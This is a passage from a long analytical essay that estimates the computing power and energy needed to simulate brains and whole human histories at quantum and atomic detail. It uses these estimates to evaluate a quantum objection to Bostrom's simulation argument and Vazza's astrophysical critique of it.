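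Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other well-known hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. It does help with quantum systems, because it also counts the solutions of a puzzle. With a suitable set of gates, every path through a quantum computation contributes the same amount to an amplitude, with a plus or minus sign. The amplitude is then the number of plus paths minus the number of minus paths, times a known factor. Because the two numbers nearly cancel, approximate counts can fail for the same reason as random sampling, but exact counts avoid the sign problem.

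Meichanetzidis and colleagues found that this helps very little. The puzzle has variables for the gates as well as the qubits, so a long computation makes a huge puzzle. The new method beats the plain list of amplitudes only if the number of gates per qubit grows more slowly than √(log n), where n is the number of qubits. For 10^27 qubits, √(log n) is less than ten, while a second of brain activity takes about 10^17 steps.

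The algorithm would not help in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. A puzzle for one second of a brain, at one gate per qubit per step, would have very roughly 2^146 of them, far below that limit.

The refutation does not disprove BPP ≠ BQP, but it removes some supporting arguments. Several theorems on how slow classical simulation of quantum circuits must be had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it. Other researchers had derived similar limits from conjectures about different problems, including 3SUM and finding all the shortest paths in a network. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that the conjectures about these two problems were both refuted in the same month, with help from an Anthropic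 model. The improvements were minute (for 3SUM, the exponent went from 2 to 1.9992), but the conjectures had ruled out any such improvement, and many experts had believed them for decades.

Other beliefs about hardness have held up. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The conjecture is that no short recipe of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Permanents give the amplitudes for identical photons passing through a network of mirrors. The proofs show that the recipe must grow faster than any polynomial as the table grows, but they fall far short of showing that it must grow exponentially, and they don't cover algorithms that do more than add and multiply.

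Even a major breakthrough in algorithms might not make it practical to simulate a brain exactly. Suppose the saving for quantum simulation in general were as large as the one for 3-SAT. Ignoring constants, the exponent for a brain modelled with one qubit per atom would fall from 1.4×10^26 to about 1.5×10^25, and the number of steps would still have more than 10^24 digits. A method that took n^(log n) steps, which theorists would regard as revolutionary, would still need about 10^2,400 steps for 10^27 qubits. An ordinary computer could calculate a brain's exact quantum state only with a polynomial-time method that had a small exponent. If BPP ≠ BQP, no such method exists for quantum systems in general, and a defender of Bostrom who wants to use one would have to show that brains are an exception.

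## The cost of computing a person molecule by molecule

Chemists routinely calculate how molecules with thousands of electrons behave, although no computer could store the exact quantum state of even a hundred of those electrons. They make these calculations by leaving out most of the state. Simulators could treat a brain the same way, and the work would grow roughly in proportion to the number of atoms.

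### Separating nuclei from electrons

Even the lightest nucleus is about 1,800 times heavier than an electron. Electrons therefore move much faster, and they usually settle into a steady state before the nuclei have moved noticeably. The Born–Oppenheimer approximation uses this difference to treat electrons and nuclei separately. The computer holds the nuclei still and calculates the energy of the electrons around them. It then calculates how that energy would change if each nucleus moved slightly, which gives the force on the nucleus. It moves the nuclei according to Newton's laws for about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), then repeats the calculation.

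In *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (2024), the quantum chemist Garnet Chan justifies treating nuclei classically by estimating how far quantum effects blur a particle's position at room temperature. For an electron, the distance is about 10^-9 metres, ten times the size of an atom. For nuclei, it ranges from 10^-10 to 10^-12 metres, so only the lightest, especially hydrogen, need any quantum treatment.

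The approximation fails when electrons jump to another state while the nuclei are moving, as happens when light strikes a pigment in the eye. It also leaves out the tunnelling of hydrogen in enzymes unless the chemist adds a correction. Correcting these failures does not require computing the quantum state of a whole brain, because each involves only one or a few molecules.

### Density functional theory

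The electrons are harder. A full description of N electrons depends on all their positions at once, which takes 3N coordinates. Density functional theory (DFT) uses only the electron density, the average number of electrons around each point in space, which depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. For the ground state, the state of lowest energy, the density alone determines the energy:

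E = T_s + V_ne + J + E_xc

T_s is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that don't interact but have the same density as the real ones. V_ne is the attraction between electrons and nuclei, and J is the ordinary electrical repulsion within the density. Computers can calculate these three terms efficiently. E_xc contains the remaining effects of electrons staying apart. Nobody has an exact formula for it that a computer could evaluate efficiently, so chemists use approximations.

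Chan reports that good approximations come within a few kilocalories per mole of the right energy differences on standard tests with small molecules. Errors of that size can still matter, because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules must cross. At body temperature, an error of three kilocalories per mole in the barrier makes the simulated reaction about 130 times too fast or too slow. Simulators who had measured real enzymes could correct the barriers, but they could not trust DFT alone to get every barrier right. DFT is least reliable for metals such as iron, where several arrangements of the electrons have nearly the same energy.

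The computing time for ordinary DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. That is slower than exponential growth, but it would still be hopeless for a brain, which has about 1.4×10^26 atoms. The cube of that number is about 3×10^78, and that is for a single time step.

### Using the short range of entanglement

Chemists use locality to keep computing time from growing as fast as the cube of the system's size. Electrons in one part of a molecule are hardly affected by the details of distant parts, which is why an alcohol group behaves much the same in many different molecules. Entanglement is usually short-range too. In most matter at low energy, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the area of the boundary rather than the volume inside, because mainly the electrons near the boundary are entangled with those outside.

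The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) takes advantage of this. It puts the orbitals in a row and limits the bond dimension. A higher limit allows more entanglement and gives a more accurate answer. The method works best on long, thin molecules, since a row has only one dimension.

Coupled cluster theory starts from a simple description without entanglement and adds corrections in which two, three or more electrons change orbitals together. The approximation is that large rearrangements are mostly products of small ones. This works very well when the starting description is roughly right but can fail badly otherwise.

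| Method | Computing time when the number of atoms doubles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact list of amplitudes | roughly squared | impossible beyond a few dozen electrons |
| Coupled cluster, usual version | about 128 times as long | needs a good starting description |
| DMRG with a fixed bond dimension | about 8 times | loses accuracy if entanglement spreads |
| Ordinary DFT | about 8 times | unreliable for some metals |
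| Local versions of DFT and coupled cluster | about twice | neglect distant effects |
| Forces learned by a neural network | about twice | depend on the training data |
| Classical force fields | about twice | bonds cannot form or break |

The local methods already work on a large scale. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) describes DFT calculations on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that has been the world's fastest since June 2026.

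### Forces learned from quantum calculations

A molecular dynamics simulation has to recalculate the forces on the atoms at every step, and most quantum calculations are too slow for this. Chan gives the example of a drug binding to a protein. Following the atoms for 100 nanoseconds takes about 10^8 steps, so to finish within a day, a computer must calculate all the forces for each step in about a millisecond.

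The traditional solution is a classical force field, a set of simple formulas that treat bonds as springs and atoms as charged balls. *Quantum-accurate atomistic modeling of enzyme catalysis using a machine learned potential* (2026) notes that these formulas fix in advance which atoms are bonded, so they cannot model a chemical reaction. This is a serious limitation for simulating a brain, because its cells get their energy by splitting a molecule called ATP, which they could not do with fixed bonds. Simulators would have to insert each reaction separately, at a stored rate.

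A neural network can approximate the quantum forces much more closely. Researchers run DFT or a more accurate method on many small groups of atoms and train the network to predict the results from the atoms' positions. *Learning Structure, Energy, and Dynamics* (2026) surveys the usual design, in which the network gives each atom an energy that depends on the distances and angles to its neighbours, then adds up the energies. Each atom has a limited number of neighbours, so the work grows in proportion to the number of atoms, and a network trained on small groups can run on a whole protein.

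The network reproduces the errors of the calculations it was trained on and adds its own, especially for arrangements unlike any in its training data. Its results for large systems are hard to check because nobody can run the quantum calculation for them. *UBio-MolFM* (2026) simulated systems of about 10^5 atoms but could compare the forces with quantum results only for systems of at most 1,555 atoms. For larger systems, the paper checked properties that the network had not learned directly, such as the density of a liquid and the way an ion channel holds its ions. The network's force errors for protein, DNA, RNA and fat molecules were 21 to 64 percent lower than those of the best earlier networks, which suggests that the earlier networks were still some way from quantum accuracy.

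### Whether ordinary chemistry takes exponential effort

None of these shortcuts is guaranteed to work, and an objector may suspect they work only on easy molecules. If accurate answers for typical molecules took exponential effort, premise 2 of the quantum objection would hold for approximate simulations as well as exact ones.

In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022; final version 2023), Lee, Lee and colleagues examined whether quantum computers would be exponentially faster at finding the ground-state energies of typical molecules. Such an advantage requires ordinary methods to take exponential time. For chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms, the time for a local coupled cluster calculation grew almost in proportion to the length. In a series of shorter chains, the error per carbon atom stayed constant. They also tested standard models of magnets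 and of materials whose electrons interact strongly. For a three-dimensional magnet with up to a thousand sites, the time again grew almost in proportion to size, at nearly constant relative accuracy.

Lee and colleagues found no evidence that simulating typical chemistry takes exponential effort, though they stress that their examples don't settle the question for every molecule. They studied only ground states, whereas a brain is warm and always in motion. Ground-state results are still useful for that motion because, in the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, simulating moving nuclei usually requires only the electrons' ground-state energy for each arrangement of the nuclei. They add that shortcuts may work for motion as well, since heavier atoms often move classically and the surroundings often damp quantum effects.

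Chan later proposed a general formula for the cost of the best ordinary methods:

cost = R × poly(L) × poly(1/ε)

L is the size of the system, ε is the error the chemist will accept, and "poly" means a polynomial, which may have a large exponent. R is the number of starting descriptions the chemist has to try. The formula is a conjecture based on limited data, and one of Chan's own examples shows how a method can fail. For a nitrogen molecule at its normal length, making a coupled cluster calculation ten times more accurate takes about a hundred times as much computation. With the bond stretched to nearly twice that length, the same improvement takes roughly ten million times as much, and an exponential curve fits the data slightly better than a polynomial one. DMRG handles both molecules about equally well, so a chemist can avoid the problem by choosing that method.

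R can also grow exponentially, as it does in spin glasses, materials in which the magnetic interactions between atoms conflict in so many ways that finding the lowest-energy arrangement may take an exhaustive search. Chan expects these to be hard for quantum computers too. He also says that a large physical system may be unable to reach its lowest-energy state if that state is so hard to find. A simulator copying such a system would then not need to find the state either.

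### The iron-molybdenum cofactor

For years the standard example of a molecule too hard for ordinary computers was the iron-molybdenum cofactor, or FeMo-co. It sits in nitrogenase, the enzyme some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, and its core has seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphurs and a carbon. A 2017 estimate of how long a quantum computer would take to solve a model of FeMo-co inspired many others. *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (Quantum Frontiers, 2026) describes the 2017 estimate as perhaps the first of its kind for an interesting chemical problem. Most of the later estimates use a model with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, whose exact state has about 4×10^35 amplitudes.

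In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the ground-state energy of this model on ordinary computers with an uncertainty of about one kilocalorie per mole. They realized that the problem was hard because many states compete, though most are individually quite simple. The spins of the iron atoms can point up or down in 35 relevant patterns, and the remaining electrons can occupy different places, which gives 78,750 starting configurations. The team ranked these with quick calculations, then applied more accurate ones to a shrinking list of candidates. Finally, coupled cluster theory and DMRG gave energies within about 0.6 kilocalories per mole of each other. This agreement is good evidence for the estimate because the two methods have different weaknesses.

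The result relies on extrapolation. The lowest energy DMRG reached directly was 8.76 kilocalories per mole above the team's estimate, and no theory guarantees the curve they used to extrapolate across that gap. Their DMRG runs would take about 46 seconds on the American supercomputer Frontier if the program used the machine with perfect efficiency. Running DMRG until it came within one kilocalorie per mole would take 23 hours, compared with a recent estimate of 8.6 hours for a quantum computer.

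Ordinary computers have since gone further. Swayne (2026), in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*, reports that a team solved the FeMo-co problem on two of China's largest supercomputers, sustaining 1.456×10^18 operations per second on LineShine. 赵 (2026) adds, in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, that the calculations also covered intermediate stages of the enzyme's reaction, which earlier work on the resting molecule had left out.

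Quantum computers may still be cheaper for FeMo-co. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) finds ordinary methods competitive on cost for six systems, but for FeMo-co the answer depends on how one extrapolates and what a quantum computer will cost per hour. Either way, the difference is between two affordable sums of money, not an exponential barrier.

Success with one molecule also may not carry over to others. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Complex Nitrogenase Reaction Solved With Classical Methods* quotes a researcher named Whitfield, who says that twenty years of work can solve almost any single problem without producing a method that transfers. This is a fair objection to sweeping claims about chemistry, but it has less force for a brain. Animals don't have FeMo-co, which Lee and colleagues describe as one of the two largest iron–sulphur clusters in nature. The clusters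 in human cells are smaller, mostly with two or four iron atoms, and nearly everything else in the brain consists of light atoms in water, fat and protein, which coupled cluster theory usually handles well.

### The largest simulations so far

The enzyme simulations in *Quantum-accurate atomistic modeling of enzyme catalysis* contained 32,000 to 54,000 atoms, including the surrounding water, and ran on as few as eight graphics processors. Together, the runs covered about a microsecond of simulated time. The survey *Learning Structure, Energy, and Dynamics* lists a network, SO3LR, that was tested on systems of more than 200,000 atoms. Quantum hardware has been used on smaller molecules. IBM (2026) describes a team that modelled a protein of 12,635 atoms by combining quantum and ordinary computers.

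Simulations of simpler materials can include far more atoms. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) reports a run on LineShine with 1.34 trillion atoms of a magnetic material, using forces computed by a neural network. In 2019, a German team simulated 20 trillion atoms of a simple fluid with classical forces. The largest classical simulations of biological matter, such as one of a coronavirus inside a droplet of breath, have about a billion atoms. None of these runs covered more than a tiny fraction of a second. A landmark in simulated time was a 2010 run on Anton, a computer built specially for molecular dynamics, which followed a small protein in water for one millisecond.

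1.34 trillion atoms of brain tissue would fit in a cube 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre wide, much smaller than the body of a typical neuron. The whole brain has about 100 trillion times as many atoms.

Biologists have simulated one whole living thing, at a coarser level of detail. It is JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a laboratory-made genome of fewer than 500 genes, close to the minimum for life. In 2023, researchers built a molecular model of the entire cell from 561 million beads, which represented more than six billion atoms. A model from 2025 and 2026, by a team led from the University of Illinois, follows the cell in three dimensions through its whole cycle of about 100 minutes, from birth to division. It tracks molecules rather than atoms as they spread and react, using measured or estimated reaction rates, and represents the DNA as a chain of beads.

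Simulating the same cell cycle atom by atom, at a thousand operations per atom per step, would take LineShine about half a million years. The Illinois model reproduces measurements such as the cell's doubling time with a tiny fraction of that computation. It is an effective model, which saves computation by giving the right behaviour at one level without tracking the level below. It depends on knowing the rates, and biologists know far fewer of them for a neuron.

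### A brain and a body, atom by atom

The cost of molecular dynamics for each second of simulated life is a simple product:

operations per second = atoms × steps per second × operations per atom per step

A brain has about 1.4×10^26 atoms, and a simulation with one-femtosecond steps needs 10^15 steps per simulated second. At 10^3 operations per atom per step, a low figure for a classical force field, the total is 1.4×10^44 operations per simulated second. This is close to the 10^43 in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which counts molecules instead of atoms. If a neural network with near-quantum accuracy needs 10^6 operations per atom per step, the total rises to 1.4×10^47. A 70-kilogram body has about 7×10^27 atoms, so simulating all of it takes fifty times as many operations as simulating the brain.

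| | Operations per simulated second | Time on LineShine for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, classical forces | 1.4×10^44 | 2×10^18 years |
| Brain, near-quantum forces | 1.4×10^47 | 2×10^21 years |
| Body, classical forces | 7×10^45 | 10^20 years |
| Body, near-quantum forces | 7×10^48 | 10^23 years |

The last column uses LineShine's speed of 2.198×10^18 operations per second, from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Even the shortest time in that column is more than 100 million times the age of the universe. Storing the position and velocity of every atom in a brain would also take about 7×10^27 bytes, the memory of 500 billion LineShines. But *CerebroSim* (2026) reports that LineShine can run a model of a whole brain with 100 trillion synapses.

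Some of the assumptions hardly affect these figures. The atom count is based on a brain made of pure water, and allowing for fat and protein would change it by well under a factor of two. Chemists can lengthen the time step to two or even four femtoseconds by holding the bonds to hydrogen rigid or making the hydrogen atoms artificially heavy, which cuts the total in proportion. Electric forces reach across the whole brain, but positive and negative charges mostly cancel at a distance, and standard methods handle the rest without much extra work.

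The number of operations per atom matters more. Water has about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so each atom has roughly 400 others within one nanometre, a common cutoff for calculating forces pair by pair. That makes about 200 pairs per atom if the computer counts each pair once. At a few dozen operations per pair, each atom takes closer to 10^4 operations than 10^3, so the classical estimates should probably be ten times higher.

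The figure of 10^6 for near-quantum forces is also optimistic by present standards. The enzyme simulations ran up to millions of steps a day on as many as 32 graphics processors. If each processor can perform 5×10^13 operations per second, a simulation of 40,000 atoms running two million steps a day has more than a billion operations available per atom per step. The network used fewer than that because processors are idle much of the time until data arrives, but the real figure could easily be 10^7 or 10^8. Simpler networks can need fewer operations. In the magnetic simulation, each of LineShine's nodes handled about ten times as much work as a node of the American supercomputer Summit had in a 2022 run, with about 2.8 times the peak speed, and the researchers credit part of this gain to a simpler network.

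The classical estimate for a brain could reasonably lie anywhere from 4×10^43 to 2×10^45 operations per second, and the near-quantum one from 4×10^46 to 10^50. These are operations that the program performs, and a real computer often runs far below its headline speed. On a test that depends heavily on moving data, the speed Xinhua reports for LineShine is only one percent of its headline speed.

Simulators could greatly reduce the computation by using near-quantum forces only where bonds are changing. If ATP supplies all of the brain's 20 watts, its cells split about 2×10^20 ATP molecules a second. The bonds themselves change in about a picosecond (10^-12 seconds), so only a few hundred million splits are under way at any moment. If each split involved the thousand atoms around it, these would together make up less than two parts in 10^15 of the brain. Many other reactions also occur, and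 the program would have to recognize each one before it started, but a combined model might take little more computation than the classical one.

The planet-sized computer in Bostrom's argument performs 10^42 operations per second. Based on the table's figures, it would take 140 seconds to simulate one second of a brain with classical forces, and about 39 hours with near-quantum forces everywhere.

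## Computing power and energy available to a simulating civilization

A planet-sized computer that takes 140 seconds to simulate one second of a single brain is far too slow to simulate a human history. But a posthuman civilization could own many such computers, or build much better ones. Premise 3 of the quantum objection, that no civilization could have enough computing power, therefore depends on how much computation the laws of physics allow.

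### Physical limits on energy, speed and memory

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9×10^-21 joules. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains where it comes from. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If no other part of the memory takes it up, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

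The limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because it turns two bits into one, while a NOT gate doesn't, because a second NOT restores the original bit. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible operations, which lose no information and so have no minimum energy use.

Energy also limits speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

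t = πħ/2E

to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first. An operation has to change something, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6×10^33 for each joule. (In a long series of new states, the limit is half that.) Lloyd applies the higher figure to one kilogram of matter. By E = mc^2 it contains 9×10^16 joules, which gives 5.4×10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly.

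Lloyd does not claim that anyone could build such a machine. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is locked up in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computing. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system with some chance of being in any of its possible states, such as a warm object, can never quite reach the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers Lloyd's figure by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing. For a more realistic kilogram that uses atomic nuclei as qubits, it gives 10^39 to 10^40 operations per second. Even at 10^40, a hundred kilograms would match Bostrom's figure of 10^42 for a planet-sized computer, so his figure is cautious by comparison.

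The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found the limit on memory while studying black holes. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram within ten centimetres, this is about 2.6×10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which fills a litre, could register about 10^31 bits, a hundred billion times fewer.

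### Costs against budgets

The table compares the computation needed to simulate one complete human history, at several levels of detail, with the computing power available in three cases. The figures for the computation needed come from the sections on exact quantum states and molecular simulation. The planet-mass computer is the one in Bostrom's argument. The last two columns assume that each operation erases one bit at 300 K and the simulators capture all the light of the Sun (3.8×10^26 watts) or of the Milky Way (roughly 10^37 watts).

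| What the computer calculates | Operations | Planet-mass computer | The Sun's output | The Milky Way's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, Bostrom's highest estimate | 1.5×10^37 | 15 microseconds | 0.1 nanoseconds | 4×10^-21 seconds |
| Every atom, classical forces | 1.5×10^64 | 500 trillion years | 3.6 billion years | 50 days |
| Every atom, near-quantum forces | 1.5×10^67 | 5×10^17 years | 3.6 trillion years | 140 years |
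| Exact state, quantum computer, one gate per qubit per step | 1.5×10^64 | 500 trillion years | 3.6 billion years | 50 days |
| Exact state, quantum computer, known method for electrons | 1.5×10^82 | 5×10^32 years | 4×10^27 years | 10^17 years |
| Exact state, ordinary computer | a number with more than 10^25 digits | never | never | never |

The row for every atom with classical forces works out as follows.

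- 10^44 operations per second × 1.5×10^20 seconds of human life = 1.5×10^64 operations
- 1.5×10^64 operations × 2.9×10^-21 joules = 4.3×10^43 joules
- The Sun emits 3.8×10^26 watts × 3.2×10^7 seconds = 1.2×10^34 joules a year
- 4.3×10^43 ÷ 1.2×10^34 = 3.6 billion years

The synapse-level history needs 4.3×10^16 joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in 40 minutes.

For atom-by-atom simulation, premise 3 depends on how much of the universe a civilization controls. A single star could supply enough energy for about three such histories over a lifetime of ten billion years, while the whole galaxy could supply enough for about seven a year. No civilization could run an exact simulation on an ordinary computer. Whether one could do so on a quantum computer depends on algorithms that nobody has found yet, since the best case would take about as much energy as classical molecular dynamics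 and the known method would take more than any galaxy could supply. These estimates cover only running the simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that fitting a brain model to data beforehand can also take a lot of computing.

The planet-mass computer is much slower than the Sun's power output would allow because it uses only 2.9×10^21 watts. The Sun could power about 130,000 such computers. Cooling even one would be difficult, because radiating its heat at 300 K would require about a hundred times the surface area of Jupiter.

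### Bits per operation, temperature and reversible computing

The figure of one erased bit per operation is assumed for convenience, not measured. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that each operation erases 128 bits, the size of two high-precision numbers. It calculates that a simulated brain performing 6.24×10^18 operations per second at body temperature would need at least 2.37 watts. At 128 bits per operation, the sunlight needed rises from 3.6 billion years' worth to 460 billion.

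A colder computer needs less energy for each erasure. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the 3.6 billion years shrink to 32 million. At 128 bits per operation, the total is again about 4 billion years. But a computer at 2.7 K could not get rid of its heat, because space is no colder than that. A computer at 30 K could, but it would need a much larger surface, because the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. A shell radiating the Sun's whole output at 300 K has a radius 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 30 K the radius is 100 times as large, nearly six times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

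In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued that because the universe is getting colder, a civilization that waited could eventually do up to 10^30 times as much computing with the same energy. Bennett and two colleagues have disputed important parts of that argument.

Reversible computing could save far more energy than cooling the computer would. It suits molecular dynamics well because Newton's laws also work backwards in time, so a program that follows them needs to erase little. If the computer erased only one bit for every million operations, the atom-by-atom history would take 3,600 years of sunlight instead of 3.6 billion.

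Errors prevent the energy needed for computing from falling to zero. Correcting an error turns several wrong states into one right state, which loses information. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) argues that, once error correction is included, the free energy a computation needs grows in proportion to the number of operations. The energy per operation could still be tiny if errors were rare. Quantum gates are reversible as well, but quantum error correction keeps resetting qubits, which erases information. The quantum computer's rows in the table are therefore probably too optimistic unless future hardware makes far fewer errors.

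### Vazza's calculation

The best-known attempt to refute the simulation hypothesis with these limits is *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025). Vazza assumes that the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours. He uses the Bekenstein bound to calculate how many bits a region can contain, then multiplies by kT ln 2 to get the energy needed to encode them. He sets T to 2.7 K, which he calls very optimistic, and applies the method to three cases.

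| Case | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to encode them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6×10^-35 metres | 3.5×10^124 | 9×10^101 joules |
| The Earth | 1.6×10^-35 metres | 9.8×10^74 | 2.6×10^52 joules |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2×10^-23 metres | 1.65×10^51 | 4.3×10^28 joules |

The first two cases go down to the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space to break down. Encoding the visible universe would take about 3×10^30 times more energy than the universe contains. Encoding the Earth would require converting a cluster of several hundred thousand stars entirely into energy, and Vazza argues that the simulators would have to use roughly that much energy again at every time step. He compares the Earth's 10^75 bits with Sandberg's 1999 estimate that a realistic Jupiter-sized computer could store about 10^47 bits. That is far too little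 to encode the Earth, but enough to store the position and velocity of every atom in about 2×10^18 brains.

In the third case, the simulators leave out any detail too small for people to detect. The shortest length that a particle can probe is roughly its wavelength,

λ = hc/E

where h is Planck's constant, so particles with more energy reveal finer detail. The most energetic cosmic rays would demand the finest resolution of all, but they stop in the atmosphere, and the simulators could keep the rest of the planet coarse. Neutrinos pass right through the Earth. Detectors have recorded them at energies of about 10^17 electronvolts, which gives a wavelength of 1.2×10^-23 metres. Vazza takes this as the coarsest resolution that a simulated Earth could have, and reduces the number of bits in proportion to the area of the smallest cell.

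Encoding this version takes only as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes, which Vazza accepts that an advanced civilization might obtain, but he objects that the simulation would run too slowly. To follow such a neutrino, the computer must update everything in the time light takes to cross one wavelength, 4.1×10^-32 seconds. Each simulated second then requires about 2.4×10^31 operations on every bit. The fastest computer that physicists can imagine is a black hole. One just large enough to store the low-resolution Earth could perform between 8×10^15 and 5.6×10^17 operations per bit per second, depending on its temperature. It would take about 100 million years to simulate one second at the lower speed and 1.3 million years at the higher. (Vazza gives 14 million years for the higher speed because he converted his 4.2×10^13 seconds incorrectly.) Even turning all the stars in the visible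 universe into energy could not supply enough power to run the simulation in real time.

In a footnote relevant to the quantum objection, Vazza writes that his neutrino length seems "safely smaller than any process known to be relevant for biology", so a simulation with simplified rules for anything smaller might reproduce living things correctly. If some biological process depended on smaller scales, the simulation would need even more computing power and energy. But an atom is about ten trillion times wider than the neutrino length, and this resolution is needed only for neutrino detectors, not for any known process in the brain.

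The time step also depends entirely on the neutrinos. With the step of about 10^-15 seconds used in molecular dynamics, and one operation per bit, Vazza's black hole would simulate the Earth between 8 and 560 times faster than real time. Vazza himself considers a step of 10^-20 seconds, which is longer than the neutrino step and was the shortest interval anyone had directly measured in a laboratory. At that step, a simulated second would take at most about 10,000 seconds to compute.

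Vazza's energy figures also misapply Landauer's principle to storing information. The principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and writing known data into blank memory erases nothing. Counting that energy for every bit at each step would make sense only if the computer erased its entire memory each time. Vazza notes that reversible computing exists but replies that error correction still requires erasure. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, answers that reversible computing may greatly reduce the energy needed for error correction. Vazza is right that some erasure is unavoidable, but that does not justify counting every bit as erased at every step.

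### The same formula for one person

Vazza does not calculate the figure for a single human being, but his formula makes it easy. A person weighing 70 kilograms contains 6.3×10^18 joules of mass-energy. With a radius of one metre, the Bekenstein bound is

I = 2π × 6.3×10^18 × 1 / (1.05×10^-34 × 3×10^8 × 0.693) ≈ 1.8×10^45 bits.

At 2.7 K, encoding this person would take 4.6×10^22 joules by Vazza's method, about as much as the Sun emits in a ten-thousandth of a second.

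The bound is far higher than the information in a real body. Thermal entropy measures the number of bits needed to specify the microscopic state of matter at a given temperature. Treating the brain as 1.4 kilograms of water at 37 °C gives about 6×10^26 bits, or roughly four per atom. The same calculation for the whole body gives 3×10^28 bits, and the bound is 6×10^16 times larger. It is so high because it includes every state that 70 kilograms of mass-energy could take in that space, including pure radiation, and almost none of those states contain a person.

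The low-resolution version of the formula gives too few bits rather than too many. Scaled down to the neutrino length, the 1.8×10^45 bits become 3×10^21, or about one bit for every two million atoms in the body. That isn't enough to describe a person, let alone at a resolution far finer than an atom. Thermal entropy gives a much better estimate. Erasing the brain's 6×10^26 bits once at 300 K would take 1.7 million joules, as much as a 20-watt brain uses in a day.

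### The dispute over what Vazza refuted

Bostrom objects that nobody needs to simulate the whole Earth. He also argues that even if complete simulations were possible, the same computing power could run a far larger number of simplified ones. A simulated person would therefore probably be in a simplified simulation, which Vazza's calculation does not cover.

Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in the same journal with *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. In an essay about the reply, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that Vazza's three conclusions are probably correct but deny that these apply to Bostrom's proposal, which requires simulated experience rather than a simulated planet. They focus on a paragraph near the end of Vazza's paper, where he accepts that simulating a single brain and feeding it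 a detailed hallucination poses no obvious computing problem. He argues that with many people, a shared world soon requires a model of the Earth at very small scales, because some of them do physics experiments. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it. They are right. A simulation has to give consistent results to the people who run a neutrino detector, but Vazza does not show that this requires computing the planet's whole interior.

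Edge and Brown are less convincing about how much computation it takes to simulate experience. They suggest it may take little, citing an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that human behaviour involves only about 10 bits per second. But that figure measures the brain's output, not the computation needed to produce it. A chess move carries about five bits, and a computer may perform billions of operations to choose it. Edge and Brown concede that those 10 bits might take a lot of computation, but they don't estimate how much.

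In a March 2026 preprint, Perrella, D'Amore and Maffettone propose, by analogy with the immune system, that a simulation could calculate only the states that interactions require. The human body can in principle make about 10^15 different T-cell receptors, the molecules with which certain immune cells recognize infections, but a particular infection might activate only about 10^6 types of cell. Dividing the second number by the first gives what they call a "load reduction factor" of 10^-9.

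They admit they cannot estimate the factor for a universe, and their definition of an interaction may remove most of the saving. They count any physical system as an observer, even a single particle, to avoid giving conscious observers a special role. The molecules in a brain collide constantly, so by this definition almost everything in it would need calculating almost all the time. The proposal would therefore save very little computation in a person, although it would save computation in empty space.

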